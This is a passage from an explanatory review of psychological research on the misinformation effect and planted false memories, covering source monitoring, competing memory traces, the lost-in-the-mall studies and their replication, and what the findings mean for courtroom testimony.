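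Belli and others proposed in 1992 that the delay before the test matters more. The scores that Payne and colleagues list support this less than they first seem to, because much of the difference disappears on closer inspection.

| Results included | Number | Controls | Misled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test within an hour | 30 | 73.9% | 71.3% | 2.6 points |
| Test after a day or more | 14 | 79.9% | 72.5% | 7.4 points |
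| Test after a day or more, without two studies of children | 9 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 2.8 points |

The five largest gaps in the collection, between 12 and 18 points, come from two studies of children by overlapping teams. Without them, a delay of a day or more makes almost no difference, and the pooled gap shrinks to 2.6 points, meaning that roughly one in ten people who would otherwise have remembered do not. Young children may really be more vulnerable. Toglia and others found impairment in four-year-olds but not in eight-year-olds. But Zaragoza, in separate work with children, found gaps between −3 and 6 points.

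Few experiments have compared short and long delays directly, and doing so is difficult. To keep scores from being too high at the short delay or too low at the long one, Belli and others showed each slide for 0.3 seconds to people tested soon afterwards and for 5 seconds to people tested later. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from how well they saw the slides rather than from the delay.

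The modified test may also understate how much people lose in ordinary questioning. It shows them the hammer again, which could revive a memory they would not have recalled on their own. A police officer who asks "What tool did he use?" gives no such help. Payne and colleagues note that, in experiments with word pairs, learning something new interferes much more with recalling the old item than with recognising it. They recommend testing recall as well, and cite a 1994 experiment in which Belli, Lindsay and others found a misinformation effect using recall.

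### New memories without damage

Loftus and Hoffman (1989) argue that, in a typical experiment, most of the misinformation effect comes from people who have no memory of the original detail and accept the false one. They think impairment of the original memory plays some part and pure guessing little or none. Loftus had earlier claimed that impairment was the main cause.

They illustrate this with a man called Mike who sees a robber take a hammer from a hardware store. Another customer, Maria, tells him it was a screwdriver, and he tells the police it was a screwdriver. He could give this answer for any of four reasons. He may not have noticed the hammer and may be repeating what Maria said. He may remember both tools but trust Maria's memory more than his own. He may have missed both the hammer and Maria's remark and be guessing. Or Maria's remark may have altered or suppressed his memory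 of the hammer.

Timing changes how often each reason applies. If months pass between the robbery and Maria's remark, Mike has probably forgotten the hammer and will probably accept that it was a screwdriver. If Maria speaks to him within minutes but the police wait months to question him, he has probably forgotten both tools and will be guessing.

Loftus and Hoffman argue that accepting a false detail deserves as much attention as losing a true one. A person who never noticed the hammer has no memory of it to damage, but may form a new memory of a screwdriver that seems as real as something they saw. In the soft-drink experiment, misled students who wrongly accepted the false brand averaged 3.6 out of 5 for confidence. Those who correctly rejected it averaged 3.0, and controls who correctly recognised the real brand averaged 3.8. In a 1987 experiment with the office slides, Donders, Schooler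 and Loftus found that misled people who chose the false detail gave the fastest answers. People who are guessing tend to be slow and unsure, so these results suggest that the misled people who chose false details were not just guessing.

Quick, confident answers are unlikely to be guesses, but someone who simply believed the written account would also answer that way. To find out whether people remember seeing the screwdriver, researchers have to ask them where the detail came from, as they do in source-monitoring studies.

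A false report misleads a court equally whether or not the witness once knew the truth. The difference matters more to an investigator, because a better interview might recover a memory that has survived but not one that never formed.

### Are people just giving the expected answer?

Another possible explanation is demand characteristics, where misled people remember the original but give the answer they think the researcher wants. The 1978 check for this relied on participants admitting it afterwards. Wiechert and colleagues tested the idea by giving people a reason to answer honestly.

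They began by repeating the 1978 experiment on delays. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second online session, they read statements from other witnesses that mentioned the right traffic sign, the wrong one or none. On a two-option test, misled participants reported the correct sign less often than controls. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the slides, questionnaire or students of the 1970s. But this kind of test doesn't rule out any of McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanations, and participants could still have been trying to please the researchers.

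The next experiment used the same procedure with four options, and people bet points on their answers according to how confident they were. Someone who remembers a stop sign has a reason to bet on it, whatever the researchers seem to want. Misled people still did worse, though by less than before, so demand characteristics cannot be the whole explanation.

Wiechert and colleagues conclude that participants' wish to please is part of the misinformation effect, since the effect shrank. That conclusion is less certain, because the number of options also changed. In the hammer example, adding two options lowers the control group's score from 70% to 55%, because the 60 people who don't remember now guess right only a quarter of the time. The misled group's score falls from 55% to 47.5%. The gap between the groups halves from 15 points to 7.5, even though nobody in the example is trying to please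 anyone.

Betting also has no effect on people who trust the other witness more than themselves. Someone who remembers a stop sign but thinks the witness had a better view will sincerely bet on the yield sign. The experiment separates honest answers from strategic ones, but some of the honest answers come from people who deliberately defer to the witness.

In another experiment, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, giving people the misleading version before the original. According to some theories, people keep both versions in memory and report whichever comes to mind more readily. If so, a misleading version should still sway some people when it comes first. The researchers found no misinformation effect on a two-option test. They take this as support for theories in which new information either overwrites the older memory or blocks access to it.

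The result also poses a problem for McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation, because people who failed to notice the sign in the original event could still have filled the gap with what they had learned beforehand. However, learning about a sign in advance may make people look for it, and the original event is fresher in memory when it comes second. Wiechert and colleagues themselves warn that the order alone may explain the result.

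In the doctoral thesis *Memory on trial* (2024), Wiechert described the replication as increased support for overwriting. The team's later article treats overwriting and blocking as equally possible. A person would give the same answers whether a memory had been erased or could never be reached, and Loftus and colleagues wrote in 1985 that researchers might never be able to tell the two apart.

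## How a suggested detail comes to feel remembered

The main theory of how people judge where a remembered detail came from is the source monitoring account. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed it from work on how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) applies it to eyewitness testimony, to people who mistake someone else's idea for their own, and to readers who come to take fiction for fact.

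On this account, memories carry no reliable record of their origin, so people infer it while remembering, from the qualities of the memory itself. Memories of things they saw usually have more colour, shape and position, and more sense of where they were at the time, than memories of things they imagined, which usually have more trace of the thinking that produced them. People make most of these judgments quickly, so a vivid memory simply seems like something they saw. They can also reason more slowly, for instance by asking whether they could have read a label from where they stood, but they are less likely to do this when they are hurried or distracted, or when nobody has asked them to be careful.

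The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as wondering whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. A witness faces the same problem when deciding whether they saw the defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later.

Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus showed in 1986 that people describe real and suggested memories differently. Some of their participants had seen a yield sign in a series of slides, and others had only read about one. Those who reported seeing the sign then described it. People who had only read about it wrote longer descriptions, hedged more and said more about what they had been thinking, but gave fewer sensory details. When other people read the descriptions and tried to pick out the real memories, they did only a little better than chance.

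### From reading to "seeing"

McCloskey and Zaragoza's office slides, in which a maintenance man hides a calculator under a tool in his toolbox, illustrate how the process might work. Suppose a participant, Anna, spends five seconds looking at the slide with the hammer and pays attention mostly to the calculator. A few minutes later she reads that the man hid the calculator under a screwdriver. To follow the sentence, she pictures a screwdriver in the toolbox. She doesn't remember the hammer well enough to notice the conflict.

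Anna now has a partly visual memory of a screwdriver. The toolbox comes from a slide she saw, and only the screwdriver comes from the sentence. She also has some memory of reading the sentence, and recalling it would correct her, but the link between a detail and its source weakens over time. For example, a false detail from a distrusted source misleads fewer people at first than one from a trusted source, but after a delay the two mislead about equally often.

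When an experimenter asks Anna what tool was in the toolbox, "screwdriver" comes to mind easily, along with a picture of the toolbox. The ease and the picture are usually good signs that she saw a screwdriver. A repairman is also likely to carry one, so nothing prompts her to check. She says she saw one and may be quite sure. Higham, Luna and Bloomfield cite several studies in which people were more confident in wrong answers that came from misinformation than in their other wrong answers.

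This could happen without Anna losing her memory of the hammer, as long as she missed the conflict, forgot that she had read about the screwdriver, and applied a low standard when asked. Researchers have tested this account mainly by changing how easily people can remember where a detail came from and how carefully they check.

### Telling people that the account was wrong

If misled people only trust the written account or want to please the researcher, they should stop reporting its details once the researcher says it is wrong. Stephen Lindsay tested this in an experiment published in 1990. Participants watched the office slides while listening to a recorded narration, and later heard a second narration with misleading details. Before the memory test, Lindsay truthfully told them that the second narration contained no correct answers to the questions, and told them not to report anything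 they remembered from it.

Lindsay made it hard for one group to tell whether a detail came from the slides or the narration. That group heard the misleading narration shortly after the slides, in the same voice and similar surroundings, and took the test two days later. The other group heard it two days after the slides, in a different voice and setting, just before the test. Despite the instruction, the first group often reported the false details as things they had seen, while the second group rarely did.

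Someone who knows that the screwdriver came from the tape has every reason to leave it out, so people who reported it must have mistaken its source or guessed. The control items measure how often people guess. The difference between the groups also fits the source monitoring account better than an account based only on memory strength. The second group had heard the false details only minutes earlier, so those details should have come to mind most easily, but this group was better at rejecting them.

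In five experiments reported in 1994, Zaragoza and Lane showed participants an event, gave them misleading suggestions and then asked whether they remembered seeing particular details in it. Misled people claimed to remember seeing suggested details more often than people who had not received the suggestion. The suggestions did not always cause this mistake. It was more common when the false details were built into questions about the event than when they appeared in a written account, perhaps because answering a question makes people mentally reconstruct the scene with the false detail in it.

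In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues used a test that gave people still more freedom. They warned 72 students that the written account was wrong about some objects in the office slides. They asked the students to write down every version of each object they remembered, whether they had seen it or read about it, and to write a version twice if they remembered it from both the slides and the account.

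The students gave the false version 117 times in answer to 144 questions about misled items. In 11 of those cases (9.4%) they wrote it twice, in effect claiming that they had both seen and read it. They wrote the true version twice in 2 of 53 cases (3.7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 9.4% undercounts source errors because it leaves out any student who wrote "screwdriver" once, believing it was in the slides. The test also came 12 minutes after the slides, when memories of reading the account were fresh.

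### When careful questions remove the effect

Asking about the source can also prevent the error. In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson showed people a photograph of an office and gave some of them a description that mentioned objects not in the photograph. On a yes-or-no test, misled people often said they had seen these objects in the photograph. Others had to say whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. On this test, misled people did no worse than those who had not been misled. Zaragoza and Koshmider published similar findings the same year.

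According to the source monitoring explanation, people asked a yes-or-no question and people asked about the source of a detail have much the same memories but judge them differently. The yes-or-no question encourages them to accept anything familiar, while the source question makes them look for evidence of where the detail came from. If so, much of the misinformation effect on ordinary tests comes from a low standard of judgment, which a better question can raise.

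One complication is that the tests differed in format as well as in what they asked about. One offered two answers and the other four, which alone can change how people respond. Another is that Lindsay and Johnson gave people the misleading text straight after the photograph, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. Nuest repeated the procedure with a longer delay in a master's thesis, *And That's the Way It Was* (1993), and found that source questions still prevented the effect after a week. People with stronger mental imagery were easier to mislead, as one would expect if people mistake details they pictured for details they saw.

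Asking people where they learned a detail removed the misinformation effect in some experiments, but Zaragoza and Lane found that people still made errors when asked. Differences in how well people remembered the source may explain the different results. The question can help only if people still remember something about reading the detail, and they remember less when the suggestion closely resembled the event or made them picture it vividly.

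In *The “memory” misinformation effect may not be caused by memory failures*, Polczyk challenges the assumption that people who give the false answer must have forgotten the original or confused the sources. As McCloskey and Zaragoza argued, some may remember both versions and trust the written one more. The warned participants in the 1990 experiment had no reason to trust the written version, so trust cannot explain their errors, but it may explain many of the errors in experiments without a warning.

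### Competition between two memories

In competition accounts, the hammer and the screwdriver both stay in memory, and the question about the tool brings one to mind at the expense of the other. Source monitoring concerns how people judge a detail once it has come to mind. The two accounts predict different results for people who correctly remember that they only read about the screwdriver. If confusion about the source is the whole problem, these people should recall the hammer as well as anyone else, but if the memories compete, the screwdriver should still make the hammer harder to recall.

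Lindsay's 1990 results support the competition explanation on this point. The group that could tell the narrations apart rarely reported the false details, but they still recalled fewer true details for items with a false suggestion than for control items.

Belli and colleagues found the same pattern. Their students recalled the true version of 47.2% of control items and 36.8% of misled items, even though they were allowed to write down both versions. Guessing explains some of this gap, since a student who doesn't remember the hammer is more likely to guess if no one has suggested a screwdriver. To measure this, the researchers repeated the procedure with 36 other people but removed the critical objects from the slides, so any correct answer had to be a guess.

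| | Control items | Misled items |
|---|---|---|
| True version recalled | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct by guessing alone | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Estimated share who remembered it | 43% | 35% |

The bottom row assumes that students who did not remember an object guessed as often, and as successfully, as the 36 people who never saw it. On that assumption, nearly one in five of those who would have remembered the true version failed to recall it because of the misinformation, close to the estimate of one in five from Belli's 1989 experiments. Belli and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the eight objects for which guessing did not favour either condition, and the gap remained (49.0% against 36.5%). This one experiment is modest evidence, but their other three also found poorer recall of misled items.

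In 36 of the 144 answers about items they had been misled about, the students wrote down both versions, so some original memories clearly survived alongside the false ones. Reaction times also suggest interference. Belli and colleagues cite an experiment by Loftus and others in which misled people took longer to choose the original on the modified test, which leaves out the suggested detail. They may have needed the extra time to set aside the competing memory.

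If the original memory survives but is hard to retrieve, better reminders should bring it back. Bekerian and Bowers reported in 1983 that the misinformation effect disappeared when the test slides followed the order of the original event, though other researchers had trouble reproducing this. Under the source-monitoring account, people could confuse the two versions whichever came first. Lindsay and Johnson found a misinformation effect in 1989 when people read the misleading description before seeing the photograph, but Wiechert and colleagues found none when they reversed the order in their own experiment.

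The form of the test may matter here. In another experiment with the description first, which had 48 participants, misled people did worse than controls when the test named the objects in words, but not when it showed pictures of them. With so few people, a modest effect in the picture test could have gone undetected, but the result is what one would expect if a picture brings back the memory of the photograph better than a word does.

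### Gist and exact detail

The American psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store an exact record of an experience and a separate record of its meaning, or gist. The exact record of the toolbox includes the hammer, and the gist is that a repairman hid something under a tool. The exact record fades faster. Once it is gone, "screwdriver" fits the gist as well as "hammer" does, and if someone recently read "screwdriver", their only exact memory may be of reading that word.

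Under this theory, the meaning of a false detail matters more than its source. People should readily accept details that fit the gist, sometimes without any suggestion, and such errors can outlast true memories because the gist does. In source monitoring, the similarity between sources matters more, such as whether the same voice described both versions. Source monitoring also counts plausibility as a clue people use, so a finding that plausible suggestions mislead more people fits both theories.

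Children are worse than adults at judging the source of their memories, so source monitoring predicts that they will make more errors. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts more errors when the cause is losing exact detail, but fewer when the error depends on connecting several things by their meaning, which young children do less readily. When people study lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", adults are more likely than children to "remember" a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". This supports fuzzy-trace theory, although nobody had suggested the missing word. In the standard misinformation experiment, where someone else supplies a specific wrong detail, children tend to be easier to mislead than adults, and either theory can explain that.

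The theories are largely compatible. Losing the exact memory of the hammer makes the false detail, the screwdriver, harder to notice and also removes evidence that could show where it came from.

### Testing memory before the misinformation

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found in 2009 that answering questions about an event can make people easier to mislead about it afterwards, even though recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it. Younger and older adults watched an episode of a television drama, and some of them answered questions about it straight away. Everyone then heard a summary with false details and took a final test. People who had answered questions beforehand were more likely to report the false details.

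The researchers offered two explanations. The early questions may have helped people learn the misinformation, because someone who has just struggled to say what weapon a character used will pay attention when the summary mentions one. Recalling the true details may also have made those memories more open to interference.

Thomas, Bulevich and Chan reported in 2010 that the early test improved accuracy if people were told before the final test that the summary might be wrong. This is hard to explain if the early test had made people lose their original memories. It fits source monitoring better. People who paid attention to the false detail recall it easily, and they take that ease as a sign that they saw it unless something makes them question it.

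*Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* describes three experiments, two of which changed only the final test, which asked where details came from. When each detail on the test had come from a single source, people who had taken an early test were better at telling the sources apart. When some details had come from more than one source, the early test made people worse at this.

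If every detail in a memory test has only one source, remembering that you read about the screwdriver is enough to conclude that you did not see it. If some details appeared in both the event and the account, you could have read about the screwdriver and also seen it, so you need a separate memory of the event to tell. Witnesses outside the laboratory are usually in the second situation, since a news report or another witness will repeat much of what they really saw. An early interview may therefore preserve what a witness knows and still make them more susceptible to what they hear afterward.

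### Memories that reopen

Reconsolidation is a more drastic possibility. New memories take some hours to become stable, and according to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory can make it unstable again for a while, during which new information could change the memory itself. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux revived the idea in 2000 with an experiment on rats that had learned to fear a tone. They played the tone again, then injected a drug that blocks protein production into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The rats later showed much less fear of the tone, whereas rats that received the drug without hearing the tone again still feared it.

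For misinformation, the theory predicts that a false detail will do lasting damage to memory only if people have just recalled the event, and that the damage will appear even on tests where confusion about the source can't affect the answer. Ordinary experiments are poorly suited to testing this, because reading any account of an event reminds people of it.

In 2003, Walker and others had people learn to tap a sequence with their fingers. Those who briefly practised it the next day and then learned a second sequence were less accurate on the first one a day later. Those who learned the second sequence without that practice did not show the loss. Hupbach and others found something similar with objects in 2007. People learned one set of objects and, two days later, a second set. Those who were reminded of the first session before learning the second set later mixed objects from the second set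 into their recall of the first. They rarely made the opposite mistake, although simply confusing which set an object came from should produce errors in both directions.

The six experiments in Chan and LaPaglia (2013) came closest to testing the misinformation effect. People recalled details of a film and then received new, conflicting information. Their memory of the original details got worse, even when they recalled them 48 hours after the film, but only if the conflicting information came soon after the recall. The loss remained a day later, and the researchers concluded that confusion about where the details came from could not fully explain it.

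Other results count against the reconsolidation theory. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) repeated the finger-tapping study four times, with 64 people in total, and did not find the loss of accuracy. In three further experiments with 48 people, who learned sequences resembling phone numbers, recalling an old sequence before learning a new one seemed to protect the old one. Sederberg and others (2011) showed that a model of ordinary memory could produce Hupbach's one-sided errors without reconsolidation. In their model, the reminder brings back the setting of the first session, so people link the new objects to that setting as well as to the setting of the second session.

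The evidence that recalled memories can become unstable is stronger in animals than in people. Chan and LaPaglia's results are hard to dismiss, but the failed replications show that recall followed by new learning does not reliably rewrite a human memory. The misinformation effect as a whole does not depend on such rewriting, since people can come to "remember" a detail they never encoded in any form.

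### When the suggestion is a picture

Anna had to picture the screwdriver for herself, and how thoroughly people do this affects how often they are misled. Drivdahl and Zaragoza found in 2001 that people who answered questions about a suggested object's appearance and position were more likely to claim later that they had seen it. Loftus and colleagues cite the same work as finding that people are more easily swayed by misinformation if they score high on absorption, a tendency to become deeply involved in experiences and think in images.

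A photograph of the toolbox with a screwdriver in it would supply the colour, shape and position that people use as signs of having seen something, without the mental effort that might reveal the object as imagined. Source monitoring therefore predicts that a false picture will mislead people more than a sentence describing the same false detail. The difference should be larger for events people saw than for events they only heard, because a picture is more like seeing an event than hearing one. Asking "Did you see it or read about it?" should also help less. The question can separate a slide from a sentence, but Anna would truthfully answer that she saw the screwdriver. She would have to remember whether she saw it in the office slides or in the photograph, which is a harder judgment.

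Discrepancy detection gives a reason to expect that, for some details, a false photograph will mislead less than a false sentence. A sentence doesn't specify what the screwdriver looks like, so Anna can imagine one that fits what she half remembers. The photograph shows a particular screwdriver in a particular place, which gives her more chances to notice that something is wrong. False pictures should then work best on details that people never noticed or have largely forgotten, and poorly on those they remember well.

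The theories differ most on how a misleading picture's advantage over a misleading sentence changes with time. According to fuzzy-trace theory, the picture's exact details fade and leave the same gist as the sentence, so its advantage should shrink over the weeks. Under source monitoring, the advantage could grow for a while if people forget where they saw the picture sooner than they forget what it showed. On a competition account, the picture should hinder recall of the original even in people who know the picture is false, as the misleading narration did in Lindsay's experiment. Experiments with doctored photographs can test whether pictures mislead people, but deciding between these predictions would require comparing pictures and sentences directly at several delays.

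## From false details to memories of whole events

A witness who wrongly reports a screwdriver still saw a man with a toolbox. In the 1990s, psychologists began to ask whether suggestion could also produce a memory of an event that never happened. Their answers differ partly because they count different things as memories, so the difference between believing an event happened and recollecting it matters more here than it did for false details such as road signs.

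People can believe that an event happened without remembering it, as most adults do with their vaccinations as babies. They can also remember an event they don't believe happened, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid memory from early childhood of his nanny fighting off a man who was trying to kidnap him. He later learned that the nanny had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) gives the more common example of adults who can still "remember" hearing reindeer on the roof on Christmas Eve.

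Someone who hears a false story about their own childhood may reject it, believe it without remembering anything, or both believe and remember it. They may even keep remembering it after learning that it is untrue. Researchers who report a single "false memory rate" have to decide which of these outcomes to count.

### The lost-in-the-mall procedure

By the early 1990s, some adults were reporting memories of childhood sexual abuse that had first come to them in therapy. Loftus and others suspected that suggestive techniques had created some of these memories. To test whether that was possible, Loftus needed an event that an experimenter could ethically suggest, and chose getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five.

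An early subject, a 14-year-old boy called Chris, wrote about three real childhood events and the invented one every day for five days. A few weeks later, he described the man who had rescued him as balding, with glasses and a blue flannel shirt. He rated the clarity of this false memory at 8 out of 11, higher than two of the three real ones. When told that one of the events was false, he guessed that it was one of the real ones.

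In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) then tried the procedure on 24 people aged 18 to 53, 21 of them women. An older relative of each participant, usually a parent or sibling, described three real events from when the participant was between four and six, leaving out traumas and stories the family often told. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the participant had not got lost in a mall at around five.

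The researchers used these details to write a false story. In every version, the child got lost for a long time in a mall or large store, cried, got help from an elderly woman, and found the family again. One participant read that she had run ahead at a K-Mart to get a frozen drink and that a relative had found her crying to an elderly Chinese woman.

Participants received a booklet containing the four stories, with the false one always third, and believed that all four came from their relative. Under each story they wrote what they remembered, or "I do not remember this." One to two weeks later, an interviewer reminded them of parts of each story, pressed them in a friendly way for more detail, and asked them to keep thinking about the events but not to discuss them with anyone. A second interview followed one to two weeks after that. At the end of it, participants learned that one event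 was false and guessed which.

Participants remembered something about 49 of the 72 real events (68%). In the booklet, seven of the 24 participants reported remembering the false event, and six (25%) did so in both interviews. Loftus and Pickrell counted full and partial memories together. Partial memories could include speculation about how the event might have happened, and the article gives no rules for telling the categories apart.

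People described the false memories more briefly than the real ones and rated them as less clear. Their descriptions in the booklets averaged about 50 words for the false event and 138 for real events. Clarity ratings for the false event rose from 2.8 out of 10 in the first interview to 3.6 in the second, while those for real events stayed at 6.3. At the end, 19 of the 24 participants correctly identified the mall story as false. But some did so by elimination, including a woman who was sure of her other three memories and still said she could "totally remember" walking around the dressing rooms without her mother.

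Loftus and Pickrell called their study an "existence proof" and made no claim about how many people could be misled in this way. Six of their 24 participants were misled, but the sample was too small for a precise estimate.

### A larger replication

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the procedure in Ireland with 123 pairs, after registering their methods and analyses in advance. They held the interviews by video call and moved the story to shops the participants would have known as children. They defined a full memory as clearly remembering the event, apart from minor details, and a partial memory as any element of remembering, however small, but not speculation alone. Two people coded each transcript, and a third settled disagreements.

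The share of participants reporting a false memory rose from 15% at the booklet stage to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second, when ten people had full memories and 33 had partial ones. The final rate was at the top of the 15% to 35% range that the researchers had said in advance would count as a successful replication. They suggest that the rate rose because their interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate. One participant, who had recalled nothing the week before, described a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt and said it was odd to remember the skirt.

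Fewer participants said they remembered getting lost than the coders judged to have a memory of it. At the end of the second interview, 14% said they remembered it, and another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Of the 17 people who said they remembered, eight had already reported a memory in the booklet, before any interviewer had pressed them, and the other nine reported one only later.

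People with false memories were less sure of them than of their real memories. The 43 people whom the coders counted as having false memories rated their willingness to testify in court at 3.5 out of 10 for the false event and 6.7 for real events. In the whole sample, 85% identified the false event once they knew there was one.

Greene and colleagues followed the same people after the interviewers had explained the deception. Almost immediately, only eight people still believed the event had happened. Memory was slower to change. Thirteen people still said they remembered the event, including nine who no longer believed it had happened. Three days later, only two of the 101 people who replied both remembered and believed it, and both seemed to be thinking of a different occasion on which they had got lost. In the same survey, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along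 with the interviewer. That is more than the 14% who had said they remembered the event, so some of them may have reported a memory because they thought the interviewer expected one (an effect of demand characteristics).

Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors. The jurors thought the speaker was describing a memory in 39% of cases, while the coders thought so in 32% and the speakers themselves in 12%.

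| How the coders had classed the extract | Jurors who thought the event happened | Jurors who thought the speaker remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 70% | 73% |
| Partial memory | 63% | 50% |
| No memory | 56% | 31% |

The jurors could tell to some extent which speakers were remembering. But more than half believed the event had happened even when the speaker had no memory of it, so they can't have relied mainly on how convincing the memory was. Getting lost is a common childhood experience, and in one published extract the interviewer introduces the subject as "the time that you got lost", which gives a reader no reason to doubt it. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, add that real jurors hear cross-examination and receive instructions about credibility. The experiment shows that people can believe such reports when nobody questions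 them, which is closer to the situation of a friend or an online reader than to that of a juror.

### How the rate depends on the definition

In 2015 the psychologists Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a much higher rate of false memories for a much more serious event. They falsely told 30 students that they had committed a theft or an assault between the ages of 11 and 14 and that the police had been involved. They told another 30 that they had been through an upsetting event that was not a crime, such as a dog attack. Over three interviews about a week apart, the interviewer used social pressure, long pauses and guided imagery, in which people picture how an event might have happened. Shaw and Porter concluded that 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) had developed false memories.

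Their definition required students, among other things, to give at least ten details and to say afterwards that they had believed the event happened and had forgotten it. However, a student who accepted the accusation and then imagined the scene as instructed could meet both requirements without feeling that they remembered it.

Wade and others recoded the transcripts in 2018 using a scheme that, unlike the original coding, separates remembering an event from accepting that it happened. Of the students in the crime group, 26% had false memories and 43% had false beliefs, a total of 69%, which is almost exactly the original rate. Under a second scheme, 30% had false memories. Ordinary readers evidently make the same distinction. The recoders asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the transcripts that Shaw and Porter had classed as false memories and to rate, from 0 to 100,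 their confidence that the student was remembering. Transcripts that the recoders also classed as memories averaged 66 in one experiment and 52 in another, while those they reclassified as beliefs averaged 17 and 22.

Scoboria and others (2017) applied one coding scheme to 423 individual reports from eight studies and found that about 30% of participants had formed a false memory. According to Murphy and colleagues, this figure combines the 11% of participants who had "robust" memories, the 11% who had "full" ones and the 9% who had "partial" ones. Another 23% accepted the story to some degree without remembering it.

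| Data | Clear memories only | Partial memories added | Belief without memory added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pooled studies, 423 reports | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Planted crime, 30 people, recoded | 26% | 26% | 69% |
| Mall replication, 123 people | 8% | 35% | 66% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the 66% in the last row comes from participants' own yes-or-no answers, while coders produced the other figures. Still, the rate depends at least as much on the definition used as on the study. The replication's rate looks typical when partial memories are included but low otherwise.

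The interviewing method also affects how many people form false memories. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oeberst and others suggested plausible childhood events to participants, such as getting lost or running away. When interviewers only built rapport and said the stories came from the participants' parents, 27% formed false memories by the third interview. When they also used guided imagery, praised every detail people produced and urged them to try harder, 56% did.

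### Are the memories really false?

The psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin had argued since 2017 that researchers were counting too many reports as false memories. Some participants might believe the story without remembering it, and others might be recalling something real. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin used the Irish team's published transcripts to reanalyse the 43 cases that the team had coded as false memories.

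They divided the suggested story into six core details: the child's age, the shop, getting lost for a long time, crying, the elderly woman and the reunion with the family. People with full or partial memories explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 of these details. The average was 2.70 for full memories and 1.09 for partial ones, and nobody recalled more than four. Two of the ten people with full memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not explicitly recall getting lost.

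About half of the 43, and about one in five of the other 80 participants, also described similar events that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. In *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, an article for the general public, Andrews and Brewin (2025) write that these people clearly distinguished the real event from the suggested one. They quote a participant who said of the false story, "I don't really remember that one", and added that getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence.

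Andrews and Brewin then excluded people whose experiences may have been real, required a minimum of core details, and considered whether participants said they remembered the event. This left five people, or 4% of the sample.

The replication's recruitment figures strengthen the concern that some participants were remembering real experiences. Murphy and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a third of everyone who started, because their relatives thought they might once have got lost in a shopping mall. If the experience is that common, some of the remaining 123 probably had it too, without the relative knowing or remembering. The researchers found three people whose memory lasted from the booklet until after the debriefing, and removing them lowers the rate only from 35% to 33%. But this check could miss other real memories, because someone might recall a real episode only after a week of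 thinking about it, or give it up when a researcher says it never happened.

Loftus and Pickrell had answered an early version of this objection. They had asked people whether they remembered getting lost on a specific occasion, in a particular place with particular people, and being helped by an elderly person, not just whether they had ever been lost. They also thought that real experiences might partly explain the false memories. As a person forgets that getting lost was only a suggestion, the idea combines with real visits to the mall and stories about lost children, which makes it seem like a memory.

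Wade and others, including Loftus, centre their reply, *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), on the argument that because people reconstruct memories, even a false one should contain remnants of real experience, general knowledge and speculation. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, report the team's further point that real memories are inaccurate too. In earlier research by Wade, about 80% of the details in people's memories of real childhood events differed from what photographs of the events showed. But a photograph captures only one moment, so some of those details may still have been true.

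Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to the list of core details. According to Drouin and colleagues, they point out that none of the people with full memories mentioned their age, which is unsurprising because the story had already told them. Counting core details also gives the name of the shop as much weight as getting lost, and ignores how vivid an account is. One participant in the replication, whose memory was classed as partial, remembered only that the elderly lady was "really nice" and that it was a relief to be back with her mother. Those are memories of the false event, but a coder looking for an explicit statement about getting lost might not find one.

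This defence works well for people who blended a real episode with the suggested one, but not for someone who kept the two apart and said they didn't remember the suggested one. If coders counted such a person as having a partial false memory, they made a mistake, whatever one thinks about reconstruction. Careful readers could find out how often that happened by checking the 43 transcripts.

Neither team's coding is reliable enough yet to settle the question. Szojka and colleagues compare the two using kappa, a measure of agreement between coders where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. The original coding reached 0.60, and the reanalysis reached only 0.49 for some details.

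### Why the rate matters in court

Both sides accept that suggestion can produce a false memory of an event, since even by the lowest estimate, five people formed one. They disagree about how easily it happens. Lawyers have used the research to cast doubt on accusers, including the women who accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein, but Andrews and Brewin think the evidence is too weak to support claims in court that an entire memory is easy to plant.

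Wade and others suggest that laboratory rates may be too low, because real cases can involve stronger influences than researchers could apply. Szojka and colleagues argue that the rates are too high for child sexual abuse. In the laboratory, participants hear a coherent story that they attribute to a trusted relative, among other stories they know to be true, and have nothing to lose by accepting it. Children who have suffered abuse often have strong reasons to keep quiet, and children who have not would find the suggestion of abuse much stranger than that of getting lost in a shop. The rate of planted memories is still worth establishing as a fact about memory, but neither side can use it to estimate the number of false accusations, because that would require knowing how often real people face comparable suggestion.

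### What evidence would decide it

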